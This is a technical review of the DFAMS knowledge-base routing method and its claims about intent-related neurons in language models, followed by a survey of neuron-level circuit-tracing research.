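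A knowledge base can cover several subjects, so the second stage represents each knowledge base by several prototypes. The k-means algorithm divides the base's training vectors into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. Training then also moves each query towards its nearest prototype, but the loss for this has a weight of only 0.05, while the original loss has 0.95. On the Wikipedia data, three prototypes per knowledge base worked best. For the medical data, the published settings list 22 epochs (passes through the training data) for the first stage but only 20 in total, so it's less clear how the second stage went.

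DFAMS is designed for organisations that can't share their documents. Each one computes the feature vectors for its own training queries and sends only the vectors for joint training. Yang and colleagues say this doesn't expose the underlying text. But their formal description of the problem in the 2025 version rules out exchanging "intermediate representations" as well as documents, and the feature vectors are intermediate representations. The vectors must reveal something about each query's subject for the method to work, but Yang and colleagues don't test how much of the text someone could reconstruct from them.

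### Dividing ten documents

To route a new query, the program passes its feature vector through Align-MLP and compares the result with every prototype by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the model answers without retrieving anything. The threshold is 0.95 for the medical data, 0.85 for the Wikipedia data and 0.80 for internal company policies in Chinese.

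Otherwise, the program takes the nearest prototypes and divides the available document slots among their knowledge bases in proportion to the similarities, rounding down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ibuprofen query has these five nearest prototypes and there are ten slots:

| Knowledge base | Similarities of its prototypes | Total | Share of ten slots | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
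| PubMed | 0.97, 0.95 | 1.92 | 4.09 | 4 |
| StatPearls | 0.96, 0.90 | 1.86 | 3.97 | 3 |
| Textbooks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.94 | 1 |
| Medical Wikipedia | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest similarity is 0.97, which is above the medical threshold, so the program retrieves documents. At 0.94 it would have retrieved none. Rounding down leaves two of the ten slots empty, and the formula doesn't reassign them.

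Align-MLP's training data includes only queries that belong to one knowledge base or to none, so it has no examples of queries that need two. A split like the one above depends on the query's vector being near prototypes from several knowledge bases.

The split depends mostly on how many of the nearest prototypes belong to each knowledge base, so the number of prototypes that the program considers is an important setting. The paper's text gives three as the best number, but its chart starts at three and seems to peak at a higher number. With three prototypes at similar distances, the formula can give all ten slots to one knowledge base, about six to one and three to another, or three to each of three. The similarities have little effect on the split because those of the nearest prototypes are usually close together. Even if the textbooks' similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.50, they would still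 get one document.

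## What the selected neurons reveal about intent and subject area

Yang and colleagues tested this routing on three sets of queries. Wiki has 8,879 test queries about ten clusters of Wikipedia passages, Med has 2,975 about the four medical sources, and PEP has 344 in Chinese about a company's internal policies. About a tenth of the Wiki queries need no documents. Slightly more than a tenth need documents from several clusters, but none of the 23,240 training queries do.

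A routing decision counts as correct if it selects the right knowledge base, covers all of them when the query needs several, or retrieves nothing when the query needs nothing. The percentages of correct decisions were:

| Method | Wiki | Med | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Qwen2.5-72B | 32.47 | 48.82 | 66.86 |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 58.67 | 48.82 | 77.91 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B | 41.13 | 49.35 | 68.76 |
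| RopMura | 62.83 | 53.09 | 75.92 |
| RAGRoute | 76.07 | 69.04 | 51.47 |
| DFAMS with Qwen2.5-7B | 85.03 | 71.81 | 82.85 |
| DFAMS with Llama 3.1-8B | 84.36 | 72.57 | 81.98 |

RopMura compares the query with several prototypes for each knowledge base, while RAGRoute trains a small yes-or-no network for each one. DFAMS did better than both on all three sets, leading RAGRoute by 9 points on Wiki and 3 on Med.

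### What the routing scores measure

The Wiki labels are topics by construction. Yang and colleagues sorted a million passages into ten clusters using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They then had a language model, rather than users with a purpose, write multiple-choice questions from excerpts, and they labeled each question with the cluster that contains its excerpt.

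The boundaries between clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. The paper gives the example of Douglas MacArthur, who could belong to "Military_History" or "Honors_and_Distinguished_Individuals". This may partly explain why a 72-billion-parameter model given only the cluster names classifies a third of the Wiki queries correctly, while methods that learn from labelled queries do much better.

RAGRoute's networks take sentence vectors from a small text encoder as input, while DFAMS takes its input from a language model with 7 billion parameters and uses a different training objective. The lead on Wiki could come from any of these differences, so the table can't show how much comes from the choice of neurons.

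The fine-tuning result looks too low to be a useful comparison. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B can use all of its neurons, yet it routes only 41% of Wiki queries correctly, about half as many as a small network that reads 2,000 of those neurons, chosen at random. The fine-tuning most likely went badly.

Better routing had only a small effect on the final answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, DFAMS answered 78.94% of the Wiki questions correctly, compared with 78.40% for RAGRoute, 77.20% for searching all the documents together, and 59.30% without documents. On Med, DFAMS scored 82.82% and RopMura 82.01%. The gains were larger on two sets of questions from outside the training data. On MIRAGE, a medical benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.88% with DFAMS and 69.97% with the next best method. With Llama 3.1-8B, DFAMS led by only 1.5 points on the same questions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

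Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. DFAMS retrieves 53.83% of the relevant documents on Wiki and 42.82% on Med with both Qwen and Llama, although the two models route different shares of queries correctly. The figures are unlikely to match on both datasets by chance, so one pair may be a copying error. The Med test set has 2,975 queries in the 2026 paper and 3,356 in the 2025 version by Yang and colleagues, but the accuracies are the same to two decimal places.

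### Selected neurons against random ones

The most informative experiment compares the selected neurons with two alternatives. One is a random set of 2,000 neurons, and the other is a "full-layer" vector of 3,584 numbers. Yang and colleagues tried each of them with the trained network, Align-MLP, and again using the raw numbers directly:

| What the router reads | Wiki, untrained | Wiki, trained | Med, untrained | Med, trained |
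|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random neurons | 53.19 | 81.49 | 42.90 | 66.47 |
| "Full" vector | 64.05 | 82.42 | 52.67 | 68.36 |
| 2,000 selected neurons | 67.74 | 85.03 | 54.68 | 71.81 |

With training, the random neurons reach 81.49% on Wiki, so selection adds 3.54 points. On Med it adds 5.34. Training adds much more. On Wiki, it improves the random neurons by 28 points and the selected ones by 17. Most of the information needed for routing is therefore available from random neurons. We would expect this because each neuron's up value is a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, as the previous section showed.

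On Wiki, random neurons also beat RAGRoute by more than 5 points, so most of the 9-point lead doesn't depend on the Shapley scores. On Med, both random neurons and the full vector do worse than RAGRoute, and DFAMS beats it only with the selected neurons. Selection also looks more useful if we count routing errors, since it removes about 19% of those that remain with random neurons on Wiki and 16% on Med.

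Without training, selection adds 14.55 points on Wiki and 11.78 on Med. The gain is probably larger than with training because an untrained comparison gives every number a fixed weight. Suppose one neuron's value is always near 10, and another's is 1 for PubMed queries and −1 for StatPearls queries. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the router can barely distinguish them. A trained network can give the first number almost no weight and the second much more. Selection seems to make the label easier to read from the raw numbers, and training can have much of the same effect.

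Other parts of DFAMS have effects of similar size. Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time on Wiki:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No contrastive training between knowledge bases | 75.89 | 9.14 |
| No threshold for skipping retrieval | 79.56 | 5.47 |
| Only one source per query | 80.67 | 4.36 |
| Random neurons instead of selected ones | 81.49 | 3.54 |
| No training with prototypes | 83.28 | 1.75 |

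Removing the threshold lowers the score by 5.47 points, less than expected. In a separate test, DFAMS was right 99.95% of the time about whether a Wiki query needed documents. If it never skipped retrieval, it should get wrong all 900 queries that need no documents and lose about 10 points. Either DFAMS has another way to recognise those queries or the two tests used different data.

### What the two baselines contain

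Yang and colleagues don't specify which layers the random neurons came from. If the neurons came from layers 26 and 27, the 3.54-point gain measures the benefit of choosing particular neurons within those layers. If they came from all 28 layers, only about 140 of the 2,000 would be in the last two, and the gain could come entirely from reading later layers. In a test on PEP without the trained network, accuracy ranged from 28% for a middle layer to 73% for a late one, so the choice of layer could easily account for the 14.55-point gap in the untrained results.

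The full vector has 3,584 entries, but a layer has more than five times as many neurons, so the vector can't contain them all. The residual stream is 3,584 entries wide, so "full-layer" presumably means the stream at one layer. If so, the selected neurons in a layer can't contain more information than the stream, because they are weighted sums of its entries. They could still do better because they emphasise useful directions, or because they come from two layers instead of one. Testing a full vector from both layers would show which explanation is right.

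Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random draw of neurons and on the training run. This is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of test questions. With this many queries, that choice would rarely change a Wiki comparison by more than about one point, or a Med comparison by more than about two and a half.

The two versions of the paper give a rough idea of that variation. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, the trained full vector's accuracy fell from 83.37% to 82.42% on Wiki and from 69.65% to 68.36% on Med. Its untrained accuracy rose by 1.38 points on Wiki and fell by about a point or less on Med. The figures for random and selected neurons didn't change. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which could reflect a new run or a new definition. If it was a new run, the selected neurons' advantage over random neurons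 is probably real, but their 2.61-point advantage over the full vector on Wiki is less certain.

The learning rate matters about as much. DFAMS's headline score on Wiki, 85.03%, comes from the best of five learning rates, and the next two score 83.56% and 83.22%. The comparison with random neurons is fair only if the learning rate was tuned as thoroughly for them, which the paper doesn't address.

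### Two peaks across the layers

Yang and colleagues also add up the Shapley scores in each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the totals are high in layers 1 to 6, lower in the middle, and high again in layers 26 and 27. They report the same two peaks in all four models they tested. The five layers with the highest totals are:

| Model | Number of layers | Top five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1, 2, 4, 26, 27 |
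| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 3, 4, 5, 30, 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 1, 24, 25, 30, 35 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 3, 19, 20, 21, 23 |

The pattern is clear in the two larger models, but in the two smaller ones only one of the top five layers is early. In Qwen2.5-3B, the other four are spread over the last third of the network.

Yang and colleagues interpret the early peak as intent and the late peak as knowledge of subject areas. Their experiment can't separate the two, because each query has only one label, its knowledge base. A test would need queries that differ in purpose but not in topic, such as the ibuprofen question from a student and from a doctor, and others that differ in topic but not in purpose. The interpretation would have some support if the early peak appeared only when purpose varied and the late peak only when topic varied.

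DFAMS reads only layers 26 and 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. If intent were in the early layers, as this interpretation suggests, the feature vector would come entirely from layers that hold subject knowledge, and the routing results would provide little evidence about intent.

The peaks may not be specific to intent or subject area. A layer's total roughly estimates the damage from removing its whole feed-forward layer, and early layers matter for almost everything a model does. The first layers also stood out in Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi's scores for Llama3-8B, on tasks unrelated to choosing a knowledge base. The last layers feed almost directly into the answer, so they could also score highly on any task. Activations and gradients also differ in typical size from layer to layer, which affects any score that multiplies them. Computing the same profile for arithmetic questions, or for routing queries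 with shuffled labels, would show how much of the pattern is general.

### Five layers and three scores

To support their choice of score, Yang and colleagues compare five layers of Qwen2.5-7B on PEP. For each layer, they give the average activation, the gradient, the Shapley total and the routing accuracy without the trained network:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Shapley | Gradient (millionths) | Activation |
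|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 72.70 | 0.377 | 0.671 | 7.53 |
| 27 | 72.51 | 1.190 | 1.030 | −10.19 |
| 4 | 56.61 | 0.136 | 0.662 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 46.17 | 0.134 | 0.615 | 3.89 |
| 15 | 27.83 | 0.074 | 0.635 | 4.36 |

"Tracing intent recognition in language models with gradients and Shapley values" concludes that Shapley values follow accuracy most closely and are the most reliable way to find influential layers. Their rank correlation with accuracy is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for plain gradients and 0.5 for the size of the activation, ignoring its sign. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

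The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 comes entirely from layers 3 and 15. Their gradients are 0.615 and 0.635, and if these were swapped, gradients and Shapley values would rank the layers identically. With only five layers, a random ranking would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time and 0.8 about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that Shapley values are better than gradients, which need less computation. The sizes of the Shapley totals also don't track accuracy closely. Layer 27 has three times the total of layer 26 but about the same accuracy, while layers 3 and 4 have almost equal totals but accuracies 10 points apart.

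The first 2025 version has the same accuracies but swaps the activations, gradients and Shapley totals of layers 26 and 27. In that version, the Shapley ranking matches the accuracy ranking perfectly, so their correlation is 1 instead of 0.9. The swap has little practical importance because the two layers are almost tied on accuracy.

The accuracies also don't seem to come from the PEP test set. Its 344 queries can give a score of 72.67% or 72.97%, but not the 72.70% in the table. All five figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,088, the size of the PEP training set. If they come from that set, layer 26 answered four more queries correctly than layer 27. Using training queries is less of a problem when no network is trained, but it would still inflate the accuracies if the same queries supplied the prototypes.

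### Using another model's neurons

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues apply the "DIF profile" of one model to a different model:

| Model that reads the query | Source of the profile | Wiki | Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | 84.36 | 72.57 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen | 80.53 | 68.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 83.91 | 66.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama | 80.96 | 59.39 |

Using the borrowed profiles lowered scores by 3 to 7 points. Yang and colleagues infer from these modest losses that language models share "partially aligned routing structures".

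A simpler explanation is that almost any neurons in the later layers would work. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 500 in Qwen is no more related to neuron 500 in Llama than to any other. The paper doesn't explain how it matched neurons between the two models. If it reused the layer numbers and positions, Qwen's list would be close to a random selection from two late layers of Llama. The list's score of 80.53% on Wiki is similar to the 81.49% that random neurons reach in Qwen2.5-7B.

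On this reading, the experiment provides some of the missing evidence on random neurons. It suggests that choosing particular neurons within late layers adds about 3 or 4 points on Wiki and 4 to 7 on Med, much as in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues' scores seem to find neurons that are better than average for routing, but shared structures aren't needed to explain why the others work nearly as well.

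Model size makes a similar difference. Qwen2.5-0.5B routes 81.23% of Wiki queries correctly with its selected neurons, almost the same share as a model fourteen times as large routes with random neurons.

### Words in the intermediate layers

As further evidence, Yang and colleagues use the logit lens in a case study of two queries. This technique takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final vector into token scores. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

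The first query is about the prize money at a women's golf championship in 1981 and is labeled "Sports_and_Competitions". In Qwen2.5-7B, the list at layer 4 includes the baseball words "bullpen" and "Balk", and the lists at layers 26 and 27 include "Sports". The second query asks which album the band Unanimated released in 2021. In Llama 3.1-8B, the early layers produce mostly fragments, along with Chinese characters for "art" and "dance", and the last two layers produce "album" and "music". Yang and colleagues interpret this as a gradual refinement from broad intent to a specific meaning, concentrated in the layers with high Shapley scores.

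Two queries can't establish this, and the lists contain counterexamples. In Qwen, "Competitions" appears at layer 5 and the Chinese word for sports at layer 25, and neither layer is among its top five. The figure leaves out layers 6 to 17, where the scores are supposed to be low. With about ten tokens per layer in several languages, it's also easy to find a few that seem related. A fairer test would count sports words at each layer for many sports queries and compare the counts with those for other topics.

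Late layers tend to give more sensible lists regardless of their scores, because their vectors are closer to the matrix's usual input. The technique also uses the whole residual stream, so it doesn't isolate the selected neurons. The related words all concern the subject of the query, and nothing in the lists indicates what the person wants to do with the answer.

### Topic and purpose in other experiments

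Other researchers have looked for similar information without Shapley values. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) tried to recognise whether a prompt concerned mathematics, code or general text. They studied seven Qwen3 and Llama models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

VecStat, one of the methods, classifies prompts without using gradients. It averages the outputs of each weight matrix over the prompt's tokens, records how much they vary, and compares the results with typical values for each class. On Qwen3-8B, it was more than 99.5% accurate on four of five test sets, and 92% accurate on a set of harder mathematics problems unlike those used to set it up. In Qwen3-1.7B, the first 12 of 28 layers were enough for competitive accuracy.

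Chen and colleagues then disguised 500 mathematics problems as programming tasks. The disguise ranged from adding some programming vocabulary to rewriting the whole problem as a bug report. The results for Qwen3-8B, as the percentage of problems still classified as mathematics, were:

| Classifier | Original | Vocabulary | Structure | Bug report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network on averaged features | 77.27 | 12.67 | 4.20 | 0.00 |
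| VecStat with cosine similarity | 94.20 | 78.60 | 54.80 | 0.20 |

The trained network resembles the one in DFAMS because both take averages over the tokens of a late layer as input. It scored over 99% on ordinary problems from its own training source, but a few programming words were enough to mislead it. GPT-5, asked directly, recognised 64% of the bug reports as mathematics, so it was still possible to work out their purpose. Yang and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and until someone does, it's reasonable to suspect that the DFAMS network also relies heavily on vocabulary.

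Repeated runs matter because differences between training runs can be larger than the gains from selection. In the same paper, the trained network's score of 77.27% on the original problems had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three seeds. The variation was much smaller on familiar problems, often below 0.1 points, so the DFAMS results could be more stable than this.

Kwon's experiment on recognition and critique is a better test of intent because the object and the final message stay the same. The probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, and stayed at 0.98 or above through the rest of the network. In Llama 3.1-8B, it was already 0.99 at layer 10. When Kwon used wording that revealed the intent, the probe was perfectly accurate even at layer 6. So a probe can detect an intent in early layers when particular words mark it,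 but an intent that the model has to infer from context becomes clearer in later layers.

Kwon also removed explicit statements of what the sender wanted. A birdhouse might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests a wish for criticism. Across six models, probes identified the implied intent with accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used only the words. This is some of the better evidence that a model's internal state represents the sender's unstated purpose, although the wording accounts for part of the result.

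Representations of harmful intent also seem to strengthen with depth. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far the internal states of several models pointed in a "harm" direction, using 500 randomly sampled harmful and harmless prompts for each model. The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless ones stayed within one standard deviation of zero. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, which could account for some of the rise, so this is weaker evidence than an increase in a probe's accuracy would be.

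These experiments broadly agree that information about the query becomes readable in the early or middle layers and remains readable afterwards, with no sign of a dip in the middle. They give little support to the idea that intent comes first and subject knowledge later. The broad type of task is available within the first 12 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, while Kwon's contextual intent becomes fully readable only at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B. The models and labels differ, so this doesn't establish the opposite order either.

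A dip in Shapley scores is compatible with these results, because a middle layer may add little to the answer while the residual stream still carries information from earlier layers. The accuracy of 27.83% for layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain, since other models have plenty of readable information at that depth. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues compared the raw activations directly. A trained network could have recovered a label that was present but hard to detect.

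Kwon's steering experiment shows that a probe can read intent from a layer where steering has little effect on the model's replies. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a probe could identify the intent perfectly, but adding the intent direction to the residual stream there raised the share of replies that respected the sender's wish for recognition only from 65% to 67%. Adding the direction at layer 28 raised it to 100%.

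## Tracing a path from neuron to neuron

Two neurons can have the same attribution scores whether or not one affects the other. Suppose A and B both have an activation of 1. If the output is $A + B$, each scores 1 by gradient times activation. If B copies A and the output is $B$, each still scores 1. But removing both neurons lowers the output by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

In a path, one neuron affects the next and the last one affects the answer. DFAMS doesn't measure whether its neurons are arranged this way. Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, so at any one token the only possible connections among its 2,000 neurons are the million pairs that run from layer 26 to layer 27, and the program scores none of these pairs.

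### Influence and path scores

The influence of an upstream neuron $i$ on a downstream neuron $j$ is

$$I_{i \to j} = a_i \,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is gradient times activation with neuron $j$ in place of the output. It estimates how far $j$'s activation would fall if we set $i$ to zero. For two neurons at the same token in plain feed-forward layers, the direct influence is

$$I_{i \to j} = a_i\, (w_i^{\text{out}} \cdot w_j^{\text{in}})\, \sigma'(z_j),$$

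where $w_i^{\text{out}}$ is the row that $i$ adds to the residual stream, $w_j^{\text{in}}$ is the column that $j$ reads, and $z_j$ is $j$'s input before the nonlinearity. (This ignores normalization.) The influence is large when $i$ writes in a direction that $j$ reads and $j$ isn't on a flat part of its nonlinearity.

An early version of this score comes from Yu and Ananiadou's *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023). They first located "value neurons", which directly raise the probability of the right answer, and then looked for "query neurons" that activate them. The score for a query neuron is the inner product above without the slope $\sigma'$. On questions about facts such as capitals and colours, switching off 1,000 query neurons per question cut the probability of the right answer by 95% in both GPT2-large and Llama-7B, compared with about 1% for 1,000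 random neurons.

They measured the answer but not the value neurons' activations, so some of the effect may not have passed through those neurons. The query neurons also varied a lot from question to question. In Llama-7B, only about 5% of the top 300 recurred on more than half of the questions of the same type, compared with 14% of the value neurons. If intent works similarly, a fixed list like the one in DFAMS would miss more of the early part of a path than of the end.

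To score a path from $i$ through $j$ to the output $F$, we multiply the slopes along it and then multiply by $i$'s activation:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = \frac{I_{i \to j}}{a_j}\cdot\left(a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the share of $j$'s activation that comes from $i$, times $j$'s attribution score. If $i$'s influence on $j$ is 1, $j$'s activation is 4, and $j$'s score is 2, the path's score is 0.5. Arora and colleagues call this quantity the attribution flow. On longer paths, each slope must measure only the direct effect, with the neurons in between held fixed. Otherwise the route from $i$ through $k$ to $j$ is counted twice, once by itself and once as part of the connection from $i$ to $j$.

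A neuron's total effect is the sum over all the paths that start from it. There are too many paths to list, since even at a single token, Qwen2.5-7B has about $10^{120}$ ways to choose one neuron from each layer.

### Routes that cancel

Suppose neuron A responds to drug names and has an activation of 2 on the ibuprofen query. The output $F$ is the logit for PubMed minus the logit for StatPearls. A affects $F$ only through two later neurons, B and C:

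| Route | First slope | Second slope | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → output | 0.5 | 3 | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 |
| A → C → output | 1 | −1.5 | 2 × 1 × (−1.5) = −3 |

A's effects on $F$ through the two routes cancel, so its attribution score is zero and it doesn't appear in the ranked list. The score correctly predicts that removing A won't change $F$. But if we hold C at its original activation and then remove A, $F$ falls by 3. On another query, C's gate might be closed, making its slope zero, and A would then score 3.

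We could avoid the cancellation by adding the absolute values of the path scores, which gives A a total of 6. But a neuron can then get a high total just because many weak paths pass through it.

### Crossing from one token to another

A neuron at "ibuprofen" can affect a neuron at the end of the prompt only through an attention head in a layer between them. The head has three inputs. A query vector from the later token and a key vector from the earlier one determine the attention weight, and a value vector supplies the information that the head moves. With the attention weight $\alpha$ held constant, the slope from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ through one head is

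$$\alpha\,(w_i^{\text{out}} W_V W_O \cdot w_j^{\text{in}})\,\sigma'(z_j),$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that the head applies to what it moves. A neuron can also change $\alpha$ itself, by altering the key at its own token or the query at a later one. RelP, which holds the attention weights constant, leaves out these two kinds of route. The DFAMS feature vector loses even more, because it averages each neuron over all the tokens and so discards where in the prompt the neuron was active.

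*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces all three inputs without gradients. Its method, UNPACK, starts with the amount each part adds to the answer's logit. It divides this credit among the earlier parts that supplied that part's input, and repeats until it reaches the token vectors. Attention steps can move credit to another token, while feed-forward steps keep it on the same token. One forward pass yields a list of paths, each with a positive or negative score and a label showing which of the head's inputs it used.

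UNPACK was tested on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Leaving out the marker at the start of the text, "Alice" got the most credit on 38% to 58% of prompts, depending on the settings, when the method followed only the keys. It got the most credit on 98% or 99% when the method followed all three inputs (queries, keys and values). Values alone weren't tested, so the comparison doesn't show how much RelP misses.

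The same prompts seem to contain a real case of cancellation. When UNPACK instead traces the logit for "Bob" relative to "Alice", the first "Bob" gets 22.2% of the credit and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the third name, which replaces the second "Bob", gets 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. The paper's explanation is that the model tends to copy names it has seen, but the second "Bob" also triggers a mechanism that suppresses repeated names, so the two effects nearly cancel at that token.

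UNPACK also recovered three connections between types of attention head that earlier researchers found by intervention. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the tracings, but only after filtering by the input that each connection was known to use. Without the filter, feed-forward layers and early heads rise in the ranking because many paths pass through them. Needing this filter would be a problem for tracing intent, because nobody knows the right connections in advance. The paths also run through whole feed-forward layers instead of single neurons, and the published formulas cover plain layers, not the gated ones in Qwen and Llama.

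### A circuit of neurons for grammar

The most detailed neuron-level circuits so far are for subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and measured how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs, counting a neuron separately at each token, and kept those with the highest scores. They tested these on 40 new pairs by replacing the other neurons' activations with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it.

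The neurons' positions suggest a route through the model. In sentences like these, the top neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the top neurons are mostly in the final layers and relate to the form of the verb.

Connections were much less sparse than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, and ranked the connections by attribution flow. Ranking them by direct effects worked better than ranking them by total effects. The circuit kept over 80% of the preference with about 100,000 connections left. That is around 100 connections per neuron for one of the simplest rules in English grammar, so the circuit is hardly a single path.

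They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which needs an intermediate step. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, one of which related to Texas. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The hypothesis behind DFAMS would gain similar support if changing the activity of a group of neurons that represented "a doctor is asking" changed the model's choice of source. But this kind of test only shows that each group affects the answer. Establishing a link between two groups would require suppressing the Dallas neurons and checking that the Texas neurons respond.

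### Which head a neuron acts through

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested such links directly. They studied agreement in Pythia-1b, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training. For a sentence like "The guard near the doctors", they replaced one neuron's activation at "guard" with its value from "The guards near the doctors". They then measured how far the model's preference moved from "is" towards "are", as a fraction of the shift from changing the noun itself. Next, they repeated the swap while keeping what one attention head carried from the noun to the end of the sentence at its original value:

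$$\text{effect through the head} = \text{effect of the swap} - \text{effect with the head held fixed}.$$

In an invented example, a swap has 6% of the full effect but only 1% when the head is held fixed, so 5 percentage points went through that head. For neurons after the head, the researchers swapped the head's output and then restored the neuron.

The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the route kept changing. At step 2,000, the leading head was in layer 15 and accounted for about 49% of the behaviour. By the last step, 143,000, a head in layer 13 accounted for 67% and the earlier one for only 4%. The neurons changed less. At the end of training, about 31 neurons at the subject produced half of the effect, and at least 18 of them were already in the equivalent set at step 8,000, when the layer 15 head still led. Most of the top neurons had switched to the new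 head, and a ranked list of neurons would have missed much of this change.

Yao and colleagues then reduced the final route to 18 neurons and one head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and eight are at the end of the sentence. Swapping all these parts together produced 83% of the full effect. Swapping the head and every neuron in the layers involved, about 6,000 times as many neurons, produced 88%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit still produced 82%. Some of the eight neurons at the end push against the correct verb, so even this circuit includes opposing routes.

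The selection relied partly on manual judgement, and the circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb. A second head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the information. Still, this is the best example here for a study of intent to follow. Such a study could pair two prompts that both contain the ibuprofen query, with an earlier message that mentions an exam in one and a patient in the other. Each test of a set of neurons took a second or two on Pythia-1b, so testing the 2,000 DFAMS neurons one by one in a larger model should take only hours.

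### One neuron from each layer

Another approach is to score a whole path at once. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for one neuron per layer in models that classify images. They scale the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and calculate

$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n a_n\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)}{\partial a_l}\, d\alpha,$$

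where $F$ is the probability of the correct class and JAS stands for joint attribution score. The search starts at the first layer. It tries every neuron there, keeps the one with the highest score, and moves on to the next layer with the earlier choices fixed.

The formula resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies every neuron's activation by every neuron's slope. Take two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 and constant slopes of 0.1 and 0.3. Removing both lowers the output by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while the joint score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. On the largest model, the scores average 1.009, which is more than a probability can change. The score can therefore rank sets of neurons but doesn't measure how much they contribute.

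The method ranks neurons fairly well. In a 12-layer model first trained to fill in missing parts of images, removing the 12 chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 26.5%. Removing the most active neuron in each layer lowered it by 2.8%, and removing the neurons chosen by an earlier path method lowered it by 15.7%. In the three other models, removing the new method's chosen neurons lowered accuracy by between 2.4% and 5.3%. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2% to 7%, but this is partly due to the method's design, because the search uses the correct label for each image.

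The score measures these 12 neurons' joint effect on the answer, and it could be high even if each one acted on the answer separately. Wang and colleagues don't measure whether the neuron chosen in one layer influences the neuron chosen in the next, so it's unclear whether the neurons form a path.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even a well-tested circuit may not be the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model usually has many different circuits for the same task. Its theoretical argument starts from the fact that the effects of connections add up in the residual stream. Suppose five connections add 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. The first connection gives a lead of 3 by itself, and so do two separate pairs of 2 and 1. These three circuits share no connections, and each gets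 the answer right. A real model has at least tens of thousands of connections, so the number of possible combinations is enormous, and many of them will have nearly the same total.

The number of circuits that succeed in this example also depends on how success is judged. The full lead is 9, so each of the three circuits explains only a third of it. Chen and colleagues mostly judge circuits by whether the answer is right, while the agreement studies measure how much of the model's preference a circuit accounts for. The second standard is stricter and should leave fewer alternatives, though probably more than one, since negative contributions allow other combinations with the same total.

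In their main experiment, the researchers used GPT-2 and the task with Alice and Bob. They treated attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the model's parts, with about 32,500 connections between them. They trained a search program to find a small set of connections, or circuit, that does the task while all the others are set to zero, and ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections. Both circuits were right on every test prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all those used. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many, although the paper describes the overlap as close to chance.

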